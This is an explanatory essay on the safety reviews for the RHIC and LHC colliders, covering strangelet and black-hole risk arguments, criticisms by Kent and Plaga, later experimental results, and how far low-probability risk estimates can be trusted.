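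One proposed mechanism, strangeness distillation, might work better at RHIC. A hot drop of quarks and gluons would evaporate slowly from its surface and lose more strange antiquarks than strange quarks. The strange quarks left behind would form a strangelet. The reviewers thought this very unlikely because the drop should expand and fall apart too quickly.

Jaffe and colleagues emphasise that several independent arguments would all have to be wrong for RHIC to be dangerous. The arguments are less independent than that suggests, because the ones about stability, size and charge all rely on similar rough models of quark matter. The argument about production is the strongest, because it starts from measured yields of ordinary nuclei and leaves a safety margin of many powers of ten.

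### Evidence from the Moon

Cosmic rays offered a check that depended less on theories of quark matter. The Earth is a poor test because cosmic rays mostly hit light nuclei in the air, but the Moon has no atmosphere and its soil contains iron. Iron nuclei at AGS energies or above hit iron on the Moon about 6 × 10¹⁰ times per second. That adds up to about 10²⁸ collisions in 5 billion years, and they have not turned the Moon into strange matter.

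A strangelet produced there would usually be moving fast, like other products of cosmic-ray collisions, and would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop and do any damage. For a strangelet with A = 20 and a charge of −1, Jaffe and colleagues gave the chance of stopping intact as

P = e^(−350(γ − 1))

where γ is 1 for an object at rest and increases without limit as the speed approaches that of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, this gives a 17 per cent chance of survival. At half the speed of light, the chance is less than one in 10²³.

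The reviewers expected some strangelets to emerge slowly among the fragments of the lunar nucleus. They tried four assumptions about the range of speeds and counted each lunar collision as a millionth of a RHIC collision, a slightly larger reduction than the worst of the four implied. This made the 10²⁸ lunar collisions equivalent to 10²² at RHIC. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gave an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the chance of disaster.

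The limit becomes much weaker if only collisions more like RHIC's count. In the table, "gold" includes all nuclei with more than 70 protons.

| Collisions counted on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Limit on the chance of disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
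| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1, so no limit at all |

The reviewers preferred the first row, because they thought iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold and that lower energies favoured strangelets.

### Evidence from supernovae

Dar and colleagues wanted a limit that would hold even if collisions made strangelets only at rest in the centre-of-mass frame. In that case, a strangelet produced on the Moon at RHIC's collision energy would have a Lorentz factor (γ) of about 100 and almost certainly shatter, while one produced at RHIC would be almost stationary.

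They therefore considered pairs of cosmic rays that meet nearly head-on in space, like the beams of a collider. They counted only collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead, at RHIC energies or above, in which the centre of mass moves at less than a tenth of the speed of light. If p is the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, 10 billion years of collisions would leave 10⁻⁴¹p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶p strangelets on average.

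A strangelet would convert the star and release more energy than the visible explosion of a supernova. In a galaxy of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, the number of these explosions would be

2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶p ÷ 10¹⁰ years = 2.5 × 10¹⁶p per year

Astronomers observe about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues judged that a new type half as common would have been noticed. The number above must then be less than 0.0025, which means p is less than 10⁻¹⁹. If the stars burned too slowly to look like supernovae, their combined extra light would give the same limit.

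They concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That wording is too generous, because their limit allows an average of one dangerous strangelet over that time. For the ten years that Brookhaven planned, the limit allows a chance of up to 2 × 10⁻⁸ of producing one.

This limit also has a gap. A strangelet that lived longer than about 10⁻⁷ seconds could stop in RHIC's shielding, begin absorbing nuclei and perhaps become stable as it grew. In space, the same strangelet would have almost nothing to absorb. It would decay harmlessly long before it could end up in a star, because stars take millions of years to form.

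The lunar evidence still applies to short-lived strangelets, because lunar soil would stop a slow one as quickly as shielding would. A strangelet would fall outside both limits only if it had an unusual range of speeds and a suitable lifetime. Jaffe and colleagues thought this combination highly contrived, but they conceded that no purely observational limit was completely satisfactory.

### Kent's criticism

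Adrian Kent thought both limits could fail more easily than this. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), he played devil's advocate, looking for flaws in the safety case. He argued that a limit is only as trustworthy as the assumptions behind it. To claim a risk below 2 × 10⁻¹¹, the reviewers would need to be almost as certain that iron could stand in for gold and that they had the right range of speeds, but they had not justified such confidence.

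He pointed out that if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make dangerous strangelets, the Moon provides no useful limit, even with the reviewers' own range of speeds.

Kent also found further gaps in the supernova argument:

- The limit depends on the cube of the speed below which strangelets survive collisions. If that speed were a hundredth of the speed of light instead of a tenth, the limit over RHIC's planned life would rise from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁵.
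- Strangelets might become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, which is the main material in space, but keep growing when they absorb heavier nuclei on Earth.
- In space, the recoil from repeated decays might speed a strangelet up until a collision destroyed it.

Kent also raised one danger from positive strangelets. The pressure inside the Sun could overcome their electrical repulsion, so a strangelet that reached the Sun might convert it into strange matter. Someone would have to send contaminated material there, perhaps in a spacecraft built with reused detector parts. Kent considered the risk small, and Ellis and colleagues later dismissed it because it required further unlikely assumptions.

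These objections show that it is a mistake to read the published limits as probabilities of disaster. They do not imply that a disaster is likely, and Kent said they did not affect the theoretical arguments.

The reviewers had already changed their emphasis by the time Kent's paper appeared. According to Kent, they originally claimed very large safety factors based on the Moon and other astronomical evidence. After criticism, they issued a revised report in which they thanked him for correspondence and said that the case for safety rests on theory. They held that theoretical arguments based on QCD deserve trust when they leave a margin of many powers of ten. Their estimate of strangelet production has such a margin, but they gave no comparable number for their arguments about bulk stability and charge.

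### What the experiments found

RHIC's results strengthened the production argument. Ellis and colleagues reported in 2008 that a simple thermal model, which treats the collision as a hot furnace, correctly predicted the proportions of different particles, even the rare omega, which contains three strange quarks.

In this model, each additional proton or neutron changes the yield of a nucleus by a factor of about

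e^(−(m − μ)/T)

where m is the mass of a proton or neutron, about 938 MeV, and T is the temperature. The quantity μ measures the surplus of matter over antimatter in the hot region. At higher collision energies, this surplus spreads over a larger volume and μ falls. Once μ is small, at a temperature of 165 MeV, each extra particle makes a nucleus about 300 times rarer, compared with the factor of 50 measured at the AGS.

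Ellis and his co-authors calculated that at the LHC, an ordinary nucleus with a total of 20 protons and neutrons would be about 10⁴⁹ times rarer than single protons and neutrons. A strangelet of that size should be rarer still. They had to extrapolate from lower energies because the LHC had not yet collided any nuclei, but estimates based on particles clumping together gave similar numbers.

The new data also supported two of the disputed assumptions behind the lunar limit. RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same thermal model fit the results, so iron is a more credible substitute for gold. The particles also had at least as wide a range of speeds as the 1999 review had assumed for strangelets, which makes it less plausible that strangelets would be produced only at rest. This evidence is indirect, because all the particles measured were ordinary ones.

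Results from RHIC were evidence against strangeness distillation. The hot matter fell apart within about 10⁻²³ seconds, far too fast for slow evaporation, and strange quarks and antiquarks did not emerge in the different ways that distillation would cause. A direct search with STAR, one of RHIC's detectors, found no strangelets. For strangelets heavier than about 30 protons that lived longer than 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, it limited the production rate to less than one per million head-on gold collisions. This limit is far too weak to establish safety without the production argument.

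RHIC ran for much longer than the ten years assumed in the safety review. Its last collisions, between oxygen nuclei, took place on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026) and CERN Courier's *Final collisions for the RHIC* (2026). The final run also produced RHIC's largest dataset from gold collisions at full energy.

There were far more gold collisions than planned. Wolfram Fischer, who heads Brookhaven's accelerator department, lists each run's luminosity, the number of collisions per unit of cross section. The full-energy gold runs add up to about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions per barn. Multiplying by the 6.5-barn cross section that Dar and colleagues used for lead gives about 1.3 × 10¹² collisions, more than six times the number in the safety review. This raises their supernova limit for the whole programme from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The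 production estimate rises by the same factor but remains below 10⁻³³.

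## How were dangerous black holes at the LHC ruled out?

The fear of black holes grew stronger between RHIC and the LHC. In 1999, Jaffe and colleagues could dismiss it by calculating how weak gravity is between colliding particles. A few years later, some physicists hoped that the LHC would make black holes in large numbers, which would be evidence for a new theory of gravity. CERN therefore had to show that the collider would be safe even if it made black holes.

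### Gravity in extra dimensions

To make a black hole, a collision has to squeeze its energy inside the Schwarzschild radius, the distance within which nothing can escape gravity. In ordinary gravity, this radius is about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰ metres for the LHC's full collision energy of 14 TeV. The collisions concentrate energy in a region about 10³⁰ times wider.

Two theories from 1998 and 1999 suggested that gravity might be much stronger at short range. Physicists wanted to explain why gravity is so weak compared with the other forces, and they proposed that it spreads into extra dimensions of space that the other forces can't enter. If spacetime has D dimensions in total, counting time as one, the force between two masses at a short distance r is proportional to

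1/r^(D−2)

Halving the distance between two objects makes gravity 4 times as strong in the usual four dimensions, but 16 times as strong in six. At distances larger than the extra dimensions, gravity follows the usual rule, which is why nobody would have noticed them. An extra dimension that is strongly curved, or "warped", can have a similar effect.

In some versions of these theories, gravity becomes strong at about 1 TeV, and the Schwarzschild radius of an LHC black hole grows to around 10⁻¹⁹ metres, so the collider could make one. *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008) cites a prediction of up to one per second. According to *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), most physicists thought such theories fascinating but somewhat unlikely.

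### Why a black hole should decay

If the LHC made black holes, physicists expected them to disappear almost at once through Hawking radiation, because the smallest black holes are the hottest. One made at the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, which is too short for it to cross a proton.

No experiment has been sensitive enough to detect this radiation, and Stephen Hawking's original derivation relied on assumptions that don't hold at very high energies. Other derivations avoid those assumptions and give the same result. Giddings and Mangano quote a talk by William Unruh, whose earlier work had raised doubts about the effect. Unruh concluded that "despite the shaky derivation, the effect is almost certainly right".

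Ellis and colleagues also argued, without relying on Hawking's calculation, that such black holes would decay. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it. A black hole made from two quarks has no conserved property that the quarks didn't already have, so it can turn back into similar particles. Its decay rate is also tied to its production rate, so a black hole that is easy to make should decay quickly.

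Collisions might instead make pairs of black holes that carry opposite amounts of some unknown conserved property. The lightest such black hole would be stable, but it would immediately radiate away any ordinary matter it absorbed.

A dangerous black hole would therefore have to break basic rules of quantum mechanics. The 2008 review also covered what would happen if black holes were stable anyway.

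### Black holes with an electric charge

Most black holes from the LHC would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them are charged. Cosmic rays would make the same black holes, but these would move much faster, so the safety argument depends on whether the Earth would stop them.

A charged black hole would lose energy in rock much as any other charged particle does, whatever was happening inside it. Giddings and Mangano scaled up the measured energy losses of muons, heavy relatives of the electron, and found that the Earth would stop singly charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV and the Sun those of well over 100 TeV. If such black holes were stable, billions of them would have collected in the Earth and the Sun. Both have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes are either harmless or not produced.

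This leaves black holes that lose their charge but never decay. A charged black hole can neutralise itself through the Schwinger mechanism, in which its electric field creates pairs of particles and draws in those of opposite charge. This process relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation, and nobody had found a consistent theory that included one without the other. Even a neutral black hole would tend to become charged again, because it would absorb protons more readily than the much lighter electrons.

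### Neutral black holes and the Earth

Steven Giddings, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Michelangelo Mangano, of CERN, spent nine months on the remaining case, black holes that were both stable and neutral. Their paper was not independent of the official review, because Mangano co-wrote both and the review relied on the paper for its detailed calculations.

The simplest cosmic-ray argument, that the Earth and Sun have survived similar collisions, does not show that neutral black holes are harmless, because those made by cosmic rays would pass through both bodies. A neutral black hole interacts only through gravity, and one of 14 TeV made by a cosmic ray would have at least 7,500 times as much energy as the same black hole at rest. Matter as dense as the Earth would need to be roughly 3 million kilometres thick to stop a typical one, and the Earth is less than 13,000 kilometres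 across. The Sun can't stop these black holes either.

Black holes made in the LHC would start out much slower than those made by cosmic rays. Most would still leave faster than 11 kilometres per second and escape the Earth's gravity, because the colliding quarks usually carry unequal shares of their protons' momentum. But a few might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano assumed that some would, and calculated how fast they could grow.

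### How fast one could grow

A black hole inside the Earth would gain mass at the rate

growth = π × r² × ρ × v

where r is the distance from which it can capture matter, ρ is the density of its surroundings and v is its speed through them. At first it would capture a nucleus only when its gravity overcame the electric forces holding the nucleus in place. Once r exceeded the size of an atom, matter could flow in from all sides like water down a drain.

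A black hole moving at 11 kilometres per second that could capture matter within one atomic radius would gain only about 0.06 grams a year. It could grow faster only by capturing matter from farther away, which is easy while the strong, extra-dimensional form of gravity applies and very hard once it no longer does. The danger therefore depends on the size of the extra dimensions. The more extra dimensions there are, the smaller each one has to be to account for the weakness of ordinary gravity.

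Giddings and Mangano made worst-case assumptions, using the fastest growth they could justify for black holes in the Earth, for example by treating rock as a liquid that offers no resistance, and the slowest for those in stars. The table gives the results for gravity that becomes strong at 1 TeV, except where it shows a range. The figures for white dwarfs are the longest times for any black hole the LHC could make.

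| Dimensions of spacetime | Size of the extra dimensions | Shortest growth time in the Earth | Longest growth time in a white dwarf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, strongly warped | gravity becomes ordinary at 0.2 mm | about 300,000 years | less than a century |
| 6 | 0.5 mm | tens of thousands of years | less than a thousand years |
| 7 | 4 millionths of a mm | 6 to 94 billion years | about 80 million years |
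| 8 | a tenth of an atomic radius | about 300 billion years | not used, because the star may not stop the black hole |

With eight or more dimensions, a black hole would still weigh only about 100,000 tonnes after hundreds of billions of years, long after the Sun burns out in about 5 billion years. With seven, the Earth would also outlast the Sun, though not by much in the worst case. With five or six, a black hole could be dangerous, so Giddings and Mangano used evidence from stars for those cases.

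### White dwarfs

A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. A fast black hole passing through its centre would meet almost two million times as much matter as it would crossing the Earth. It would swallow some of the particles in its path and deflect others, and both effects would slow it down.

Physicists measure this stopping power as a column density, the mass in a column one square centimetre wide running through the star. A white dwarf with the mass of the Sun has a column density of 13 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre. To stop a black hole of 14 TeV, the heaviest the LHC could make in principle, would take at most

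- 0.7 × 10¹⁵ in five dimensions
- 6.5 × 10¹⁵ in six
- 20 × 10¹⁵ in seven
- 40 × 10¹⁵ in eight.

A white dwarf as heavy as the Sun is therefore enough for the two dangerous cases. The seven-dimensional case needs one of at least 1.1 solar masses, and in eight dimensions even 1.2 solar masses is slightly too little.

The star must also have received enough cosmic rays. Many white dwarfs have strong magnetic fields, which deflect incoming charged particles and make them radiate away their energy. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for stars with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss, masses close to the Sun's or greater, and ages of at least 100 million years. They listed eight, including WD1236-495, which has 1.1 times the mass of the Sun, a field below 30,000 gauss and an age of at least a billion years.

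Only one other star on the list is both that heavy and that old, and another measurement suggests it may be lighter. But the lighter stars are adequate for five and six dimensions, where the Earth could be at risk, and two of them are about 1.5 billion years old.

The number of black holes a white dwarf would acquire also depends on whether the most energetic cosmic rays are protons or heavier nuclei. An iron nucleus shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so each hits with only a fifty-sixth of the total. If all the cosmic rays were iron, the white dwarf would acquire far fewer black holes. For 7 TeV black holes in five dimensions, the rate would fall from 21 million per million years to 72,000.

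Giddings and Mangano thought that the cosmic rays were more likely to be protons, but they checked that the argument would still hold if they were all iron nuclei. They also left out cosmic rays that would strike a white dwarf at too shallow an angle for the black hole to stop. Even so, a white dwarf would collect more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years, and one would be enough to destroy it. With their most pessimistic estimate of how much collision energy goes into a black hole, the number would still exceed 100 in 50 million years.

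The same growth formula applies to the Earth and a white dwarf, so many of its uncertainties cancel when the two are compared. In the slowest phase, a black hole would take about 19,000 times as long to grow in the Earth as in the white dwarf. If a white dwarf has survived for 100 million years, the Earth should be able to survive for about 2 trillion years.

Warping allows many cases between those listed in the table. Giddings and Mangano covered these by considering the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary form. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole's growth inside the Earth would take more than 3 billion years. If it is greater than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies at any distance.

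### Neutron stars

Neutron stars provide a further check, mainly for eight or more dimensions. Their density is more than 10¹⁴ grams per cubic centimetre, so by the column densities above, about two metres of their matter would stop even the 14 TeV black hole in eight dimensions. The black hole would then consume the star within about 10 million years, but many neutron stars are more than a billion years old.

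Neutron stars have magnetic fields of at least 100 million gauss, in which most incoming cosmic rays lose too much energy to make a black hole. Giddings and Mangano got around this by considering neutron stars that orbit a companion star. A cosmic ray can hit the companion and make a neutral black hole there, which then flies into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field.

Over a billion years, the neutron star in a typical pair would get as much exposure as it would from 2 million years of unshielded cosmic rays from every direction. If only a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons, it would still receive about ten black holes of 14 TeV. With fewer protons the number could fall below one, so this argument depends more on the composition of cosmic rays than the white dwarf argument does.

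High-energy neutrinos could avoid the problem because they have no charge and pass through magnetic fields. They should produce thousands of black holes per million years on a neutron star. But in 2008 nobody had measured how many such neutrinos there were, and Giddings and Mangano did not treat the neutrino argument as certain evidence.

### Plaga's objection

In August 2008, about a month before the LHC's first beam, the physicist Rainer Plaga argued that the safety case had missed metastable black holes, which would radiate weakly at first and dangerously once they had grown. Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that decay at once and black holes that never radiate.

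He took the idea from a model that Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms published in 2002. In standard theory, an ordinary black hole of mass M radiates with a power proportional to 1/M², so a small one is very bright. In their model, the power of a small black hole is proportional to M instead, until it reaches a threshold mass. A newly made black hole could therefore last long enough to start swallowing matter.

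In Plaga's example the threshold is 190,000 kilograms. A black hole that came to rest in the Earth would grow to about a kilogram in less than three thousandths of a second. By then it would be radiating 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb exploding every second. The pressure of the radiation would hold back the surrounding matter until the black hole was taking in only as much as it radiated. Its mass would then stay constant, and it would convert about 17,000 tonnes of the Earth into energy each year.

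The survival of white dwarfs would not rule this out. A black hole of this kind at the centre of a white dwarf would give off about a ten-millionth of the Sun's power, too little for astronomers to notice, and would take far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star. Inside the Earth, it would make the planet uninhabitable long before consuming it.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied the same month that the power was wrong by a factor of 10²³. In standard theory it depends on the radius R of the black hole:

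power ∝ 1/R²

Plaga's black hole had a radius of about 10⁻⁷ metres, so it would radiate a tenth of a microwatt. They said he got his much larger figure by using the ordinary four-dimensional relation between mass and radius where it does not apply. In ordinary gravity, a black hole of that mass would be many powers of ten smaller, and therefore far hotter.

Plaga replied in a later version of his paper that he had not used their formula and had taken the power directly from Casadio and Harms's model. He accused his critics of simply insisting on the standard theory.

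The two sides compared Plaga's black hole with different things. It radiates less than an ordinary four-dimensional black hole of the same mass, but vastly more than standard theory allows for one of the same size. Giddings and Mangano have the stronger argument, because a model that is supposed to suppress radiation should not increase it by 23 powers of ten. Plaga also conceded that nobody knew how black holes behave in the range of sizes where his example becomes dangerous. However, Giddings and Mangano's reply does not show that every metastable black hole would be harmless.

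Casadio, Harms and Sergio Fabi did their own calculation in 2009 and argued against catastrophic growth. According to Plaga, it broadly agreed with his, but they assumed a threshold below 10,000 kilograms, while he needed one above about 13,000. In one version of the model, a threshold that high would require an extra dimension curved over more than 15 thousandths of a millimetre. Experiments allowed up to 44 thousandths.

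Plaga's other objection concerned the white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes with masses at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because theory is unreliable for lighter ones. Plaga pointed out that collisions could still make lighter ones, which might interact less than expected and pass through a white dwarf.

Giddings and Mangano's short reply did not address this, and *The Black Hole Case* criticises them for answering only some of his arguments. The objection is reasonable, because in six dimensions a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun has only twice the matter needed to stop a 14 TeV black hole, compared with 20 times at 7 TeV. Neutron stars make up for much of this weakness in the evidence, because they could stop black holes that interact thousands of times more weakly. But the neutron star evidence depends on the less certain estimates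 of how many black holes reach them.

Plaga suggested raising the LHC's energy in steps of about a factor of two, checking the data for signs of danger before each increase, and stopping the machine if a metastable black hole appeared. He did not ask CERN to abandon the LHC. CERN had planned to begin physics at more than five times the previous record energy, but technical problems later reduced this to 3.5 times the record.

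### What the LHC has found

Physicists have used the LHC's detectors to search for black holes since the collider began running and have found none. They are looking for black holes that would decay immediately, so finding one would be a major discovery but not a danger. Such a black hole would burst into many energetic particles flying out in all directions, whereas ordinary violent collisions mostly produce a few narrow jets.

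The newest results are in *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (CMS Collaboration, 2026). Physicists working with CMS, one of the LHC's two largest detectors, examined roughly 10¹⁶ collisions at 13 TeV from 2016 to 2018. For each recorded event, they added up the momentum each particle carried sideways from the beam and measured how evenly the particles were spread. They then compared the results with simulated black holes in spacetimes of six, eight and ten dimensions.

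The CMS Collaboration excluded black holes lighter than 8.4 to 11.4 TeV at 95 per cent confidence, depending on the model. Even if heavier ones were possible, they would be hard to find because two quarks rarely carry nearly all the energy of their protons. The limits apply to black holes well above the energy at which gravity becomes strong. Black holes closer to that energy would break up into only a few particles, so physicists need to search for them separately. Physicists at ATLAS, another large detector at the LHC, have looked for them in events with a single jet and an electron or muon.

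These limits make it less likely that the LHC can produce black holes, but they assume that the black holes would decay into a burst of particles, as expected. A stable, neutral black hole would leave no such burst, so the evidence against it still comes mainly from theory and the survival of old stars. Plaga's metastable black hole is easier to test for. If one came to rest near the collider, it would look like a nuclear explosion within a fraction of a second, and no such explosion has happened in years of collisions at 13 TeV.

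## How far should such an assurance be trusted?

Bethe called the ignition of the atmosphere impossible, and the RHIC reviewers put the chance of vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Both conclusions are only as reliable as the reasoning behind them, and careful physicists sometimes make mistakes. Even a correct estimate does not settle how much risk is acceptable or who should decide.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

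Ord and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how much difference a possible mistake makes. Suppose physicists report that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. That figure is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) if their argument is sound (A). They cannot fully allow for a flaw in the argument, because that would take a further argument, which might also be flawed.

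The argument is either sound or unsound, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. The sum therefore becomes

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. Suppose too that disaster is unlikely even if there is a flaw, again with a chance of one in a thousand. Then

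P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the physicists refined their work and lowered the calculated risk to 10⁻²⁰, the total would still be about one in a million. When they conclude that a catastrophe is impossible, as Bethe did, the first term is zero and the whole risk comes from the second.

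A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one. But a risk calculated at one in a billion can be only very slightly lower, while it could be much higher, so allowing for mistakes raises the estimate. The correction hardly matters for everyday risks, because nobody would change a decision if a 10 per cent risk became 10.001 per cent.

### Where mistakes come from

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's law of gravity. The model applies that law to particular bodies, with their positions, speeds and masses, and leaves out whatever the analyst thinks too small to matter. The calculation then produces a number. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

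P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate for the purpose, and C means that the calculation is correct. If each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, the argument would have a chance of about three in a thousand.

All three kinds of failure have happened. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues cite the Castle Bravo bomb test as an example of a failed model, although Los Alamos scientists now dispute their explanation of it. For a failed theory, Ord's group cites Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He based it on how fast the Earth was losing heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the rock.

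Worst-case assumptions would not have saved Kelvin, because they protect against a wrong number and not against a process that nobody has thought of.

Nobody has measured how often risk assessments contain serious mistakes, so Ord and colleagues looked at other fields. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues thought one in a thousand was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

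These rates are a rough guide at best, because physics differs from medicine and many mistakes don't affect the conclusion. For example, the RHIC reviewers seem to have left a correction out of their vacuum decay limit for gold, but the omission made no practical difference. Adrian Kent, their most persistent critic, accidentally doubled one of their figures in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) and corrected it only in 2015. That mistake didn't affect his argument either. When a safety argument has a margin of many powers of ten, only a very large mistake in the numbers can overturn it, and such mistakes must be rarer than the rates above suggest. A wrong theory is more worrying, because it can make the margin meaningless.

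### The verdict on the collider reports

The supernova argument for RHIC's safety has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. That is more than a million times the upper limit Dar and his co-authors calculated for the risk of disaster, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for each year of running. But a flaw in the argument would not make disaster certain. The possibility of a flaw would outweigh the calculated limit only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, were greater than about one in 1.5 million.

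For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the number of deaths that society might accept. With a world population of 6.5 billion and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula would have to be below

1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

"Probing the Improbable" assumes a one in 10,000 chance that the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has a serious flaw, a figure it considers generous. For the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and the paper argues that nobody had given a good reason to assume a figure that low. It doesn't claim that the LHC was dangerous, but concludes that the 2008 safety review should not be the last word and that a group with expertise beyond physics should continue the work.

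Their conclusion depends heavily on P(X|not A), which they admit is the hardest quantity to estimate. The natural reply is that this probability is tiny, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is flawed. Even if Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake about white dwarfs, the LHC would be dangerous only if space had extra dimensions of the right size and the collider made black holes that lost their charge but never decayed. Someone who gave these conditions a combined chance of one in a million would put the remaining risk at 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one expected death.

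This reply works well when the mistake affects only one part of the argument. It is weaker if the underlying theory is wrong, because physicists use the same theory to judge that the other conditions are unlikely.

Independent arguments help in a similar way. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way, with arguments about decay, electric charge and old stars, each of which applies if the one before it fails.

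Real arguments tend to share assumptions, however. Suppose three arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing separately, and a one in 10,000 chance of all failing because of a shared mistake. The chance that they all fail is then about one in 10,000, rather than the one in a billion it would be if they were fully independent. Kent makes this point about RHIC, where the limits from the Moon and from supernovae rely on some of the theoretical expectations they are supposed to support.

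Some critics thought the reasoning of Ord and colleagues would also count against dropping a pencil, since nobody can show with certainty that doing so is harmless. Ord and colleagues answered that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil with the end of the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause a disaster and the two possibilities cancel out. They also applied their method to their own paper. If there is a 90 per cent chance that readers should accept the calculated risk of one in a billion, and a 10 per cent chance that one in a million is right, the combined estimate is about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the calculated risk.

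### How small is small enough?

Kent noticed that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment can go ahead. He proposed to judge the published limits by the expected number of deaths:

expected deaths = probability of catastrophe × number of people alive

With 6 billion people alive, the supernova limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for ten years of RHIC allows up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest lunar limit considered, 10⁻⁵, allows up to 60,000. For fewer than one expected death, the probability of catastrophe would have to be below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

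Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people. People generally prefer a known loss to a gamble with the same average loss, which is why they buy insurance. Society also regards the death of a whole population as at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Álvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the supernova limit, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

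That remark makes a reasonable point, because the published figures are upper limits and the true risk may be zero, as Kent himself says. His argument applies to people who offer only the limit as reassurance. They are asking the public to accept any risk up to that limit, so they should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk were that high.

He also compared the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which capped the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people at one in a million per year. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from a global catastrophe that would kill 6 billion people gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

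Counting future generations would make the standard much stricter. If 10 billion people live in each century for the next billion years, destroying the Earth now would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. That is 10 million times the present population, so the limit would fall to 10⁻²² per year. Kent accepts that this is controversial, since people disagree about whether people who never exist have lost anything.

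The first version of the RHIC reviewers' report showed little sign that they had thought about such standards. They described a limit of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Johnson (2016) points out in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that American regulators often intervene when a private company exposes people to a one in a million chance of a single death.

Kent later guessed how the mistake arose. If RHIC were certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then on the reviewers' assumptions cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been around e^(−10,000), so its survival seems to rule out any danger. But if RHIC had only a one in 10,000 chance of making one, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore hardly evidence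 against a risk of that size.

In their revised report, the reviewers removed the reassuring phrases and wrote that they did "not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". This was honest, and setting such a limit was arguably not a job for four physicists, but as a result nobody set one. According to Kent, Brookhaven was still directing readers to the unrevised version in April 2003.

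The same method can be applied to the three in a million that Arthur Compton supposedly accepted for the atomic bomb. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so the expected loss, by simple arithmetic, is

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.3 × 10⁹ ≈ 7,000 deaths

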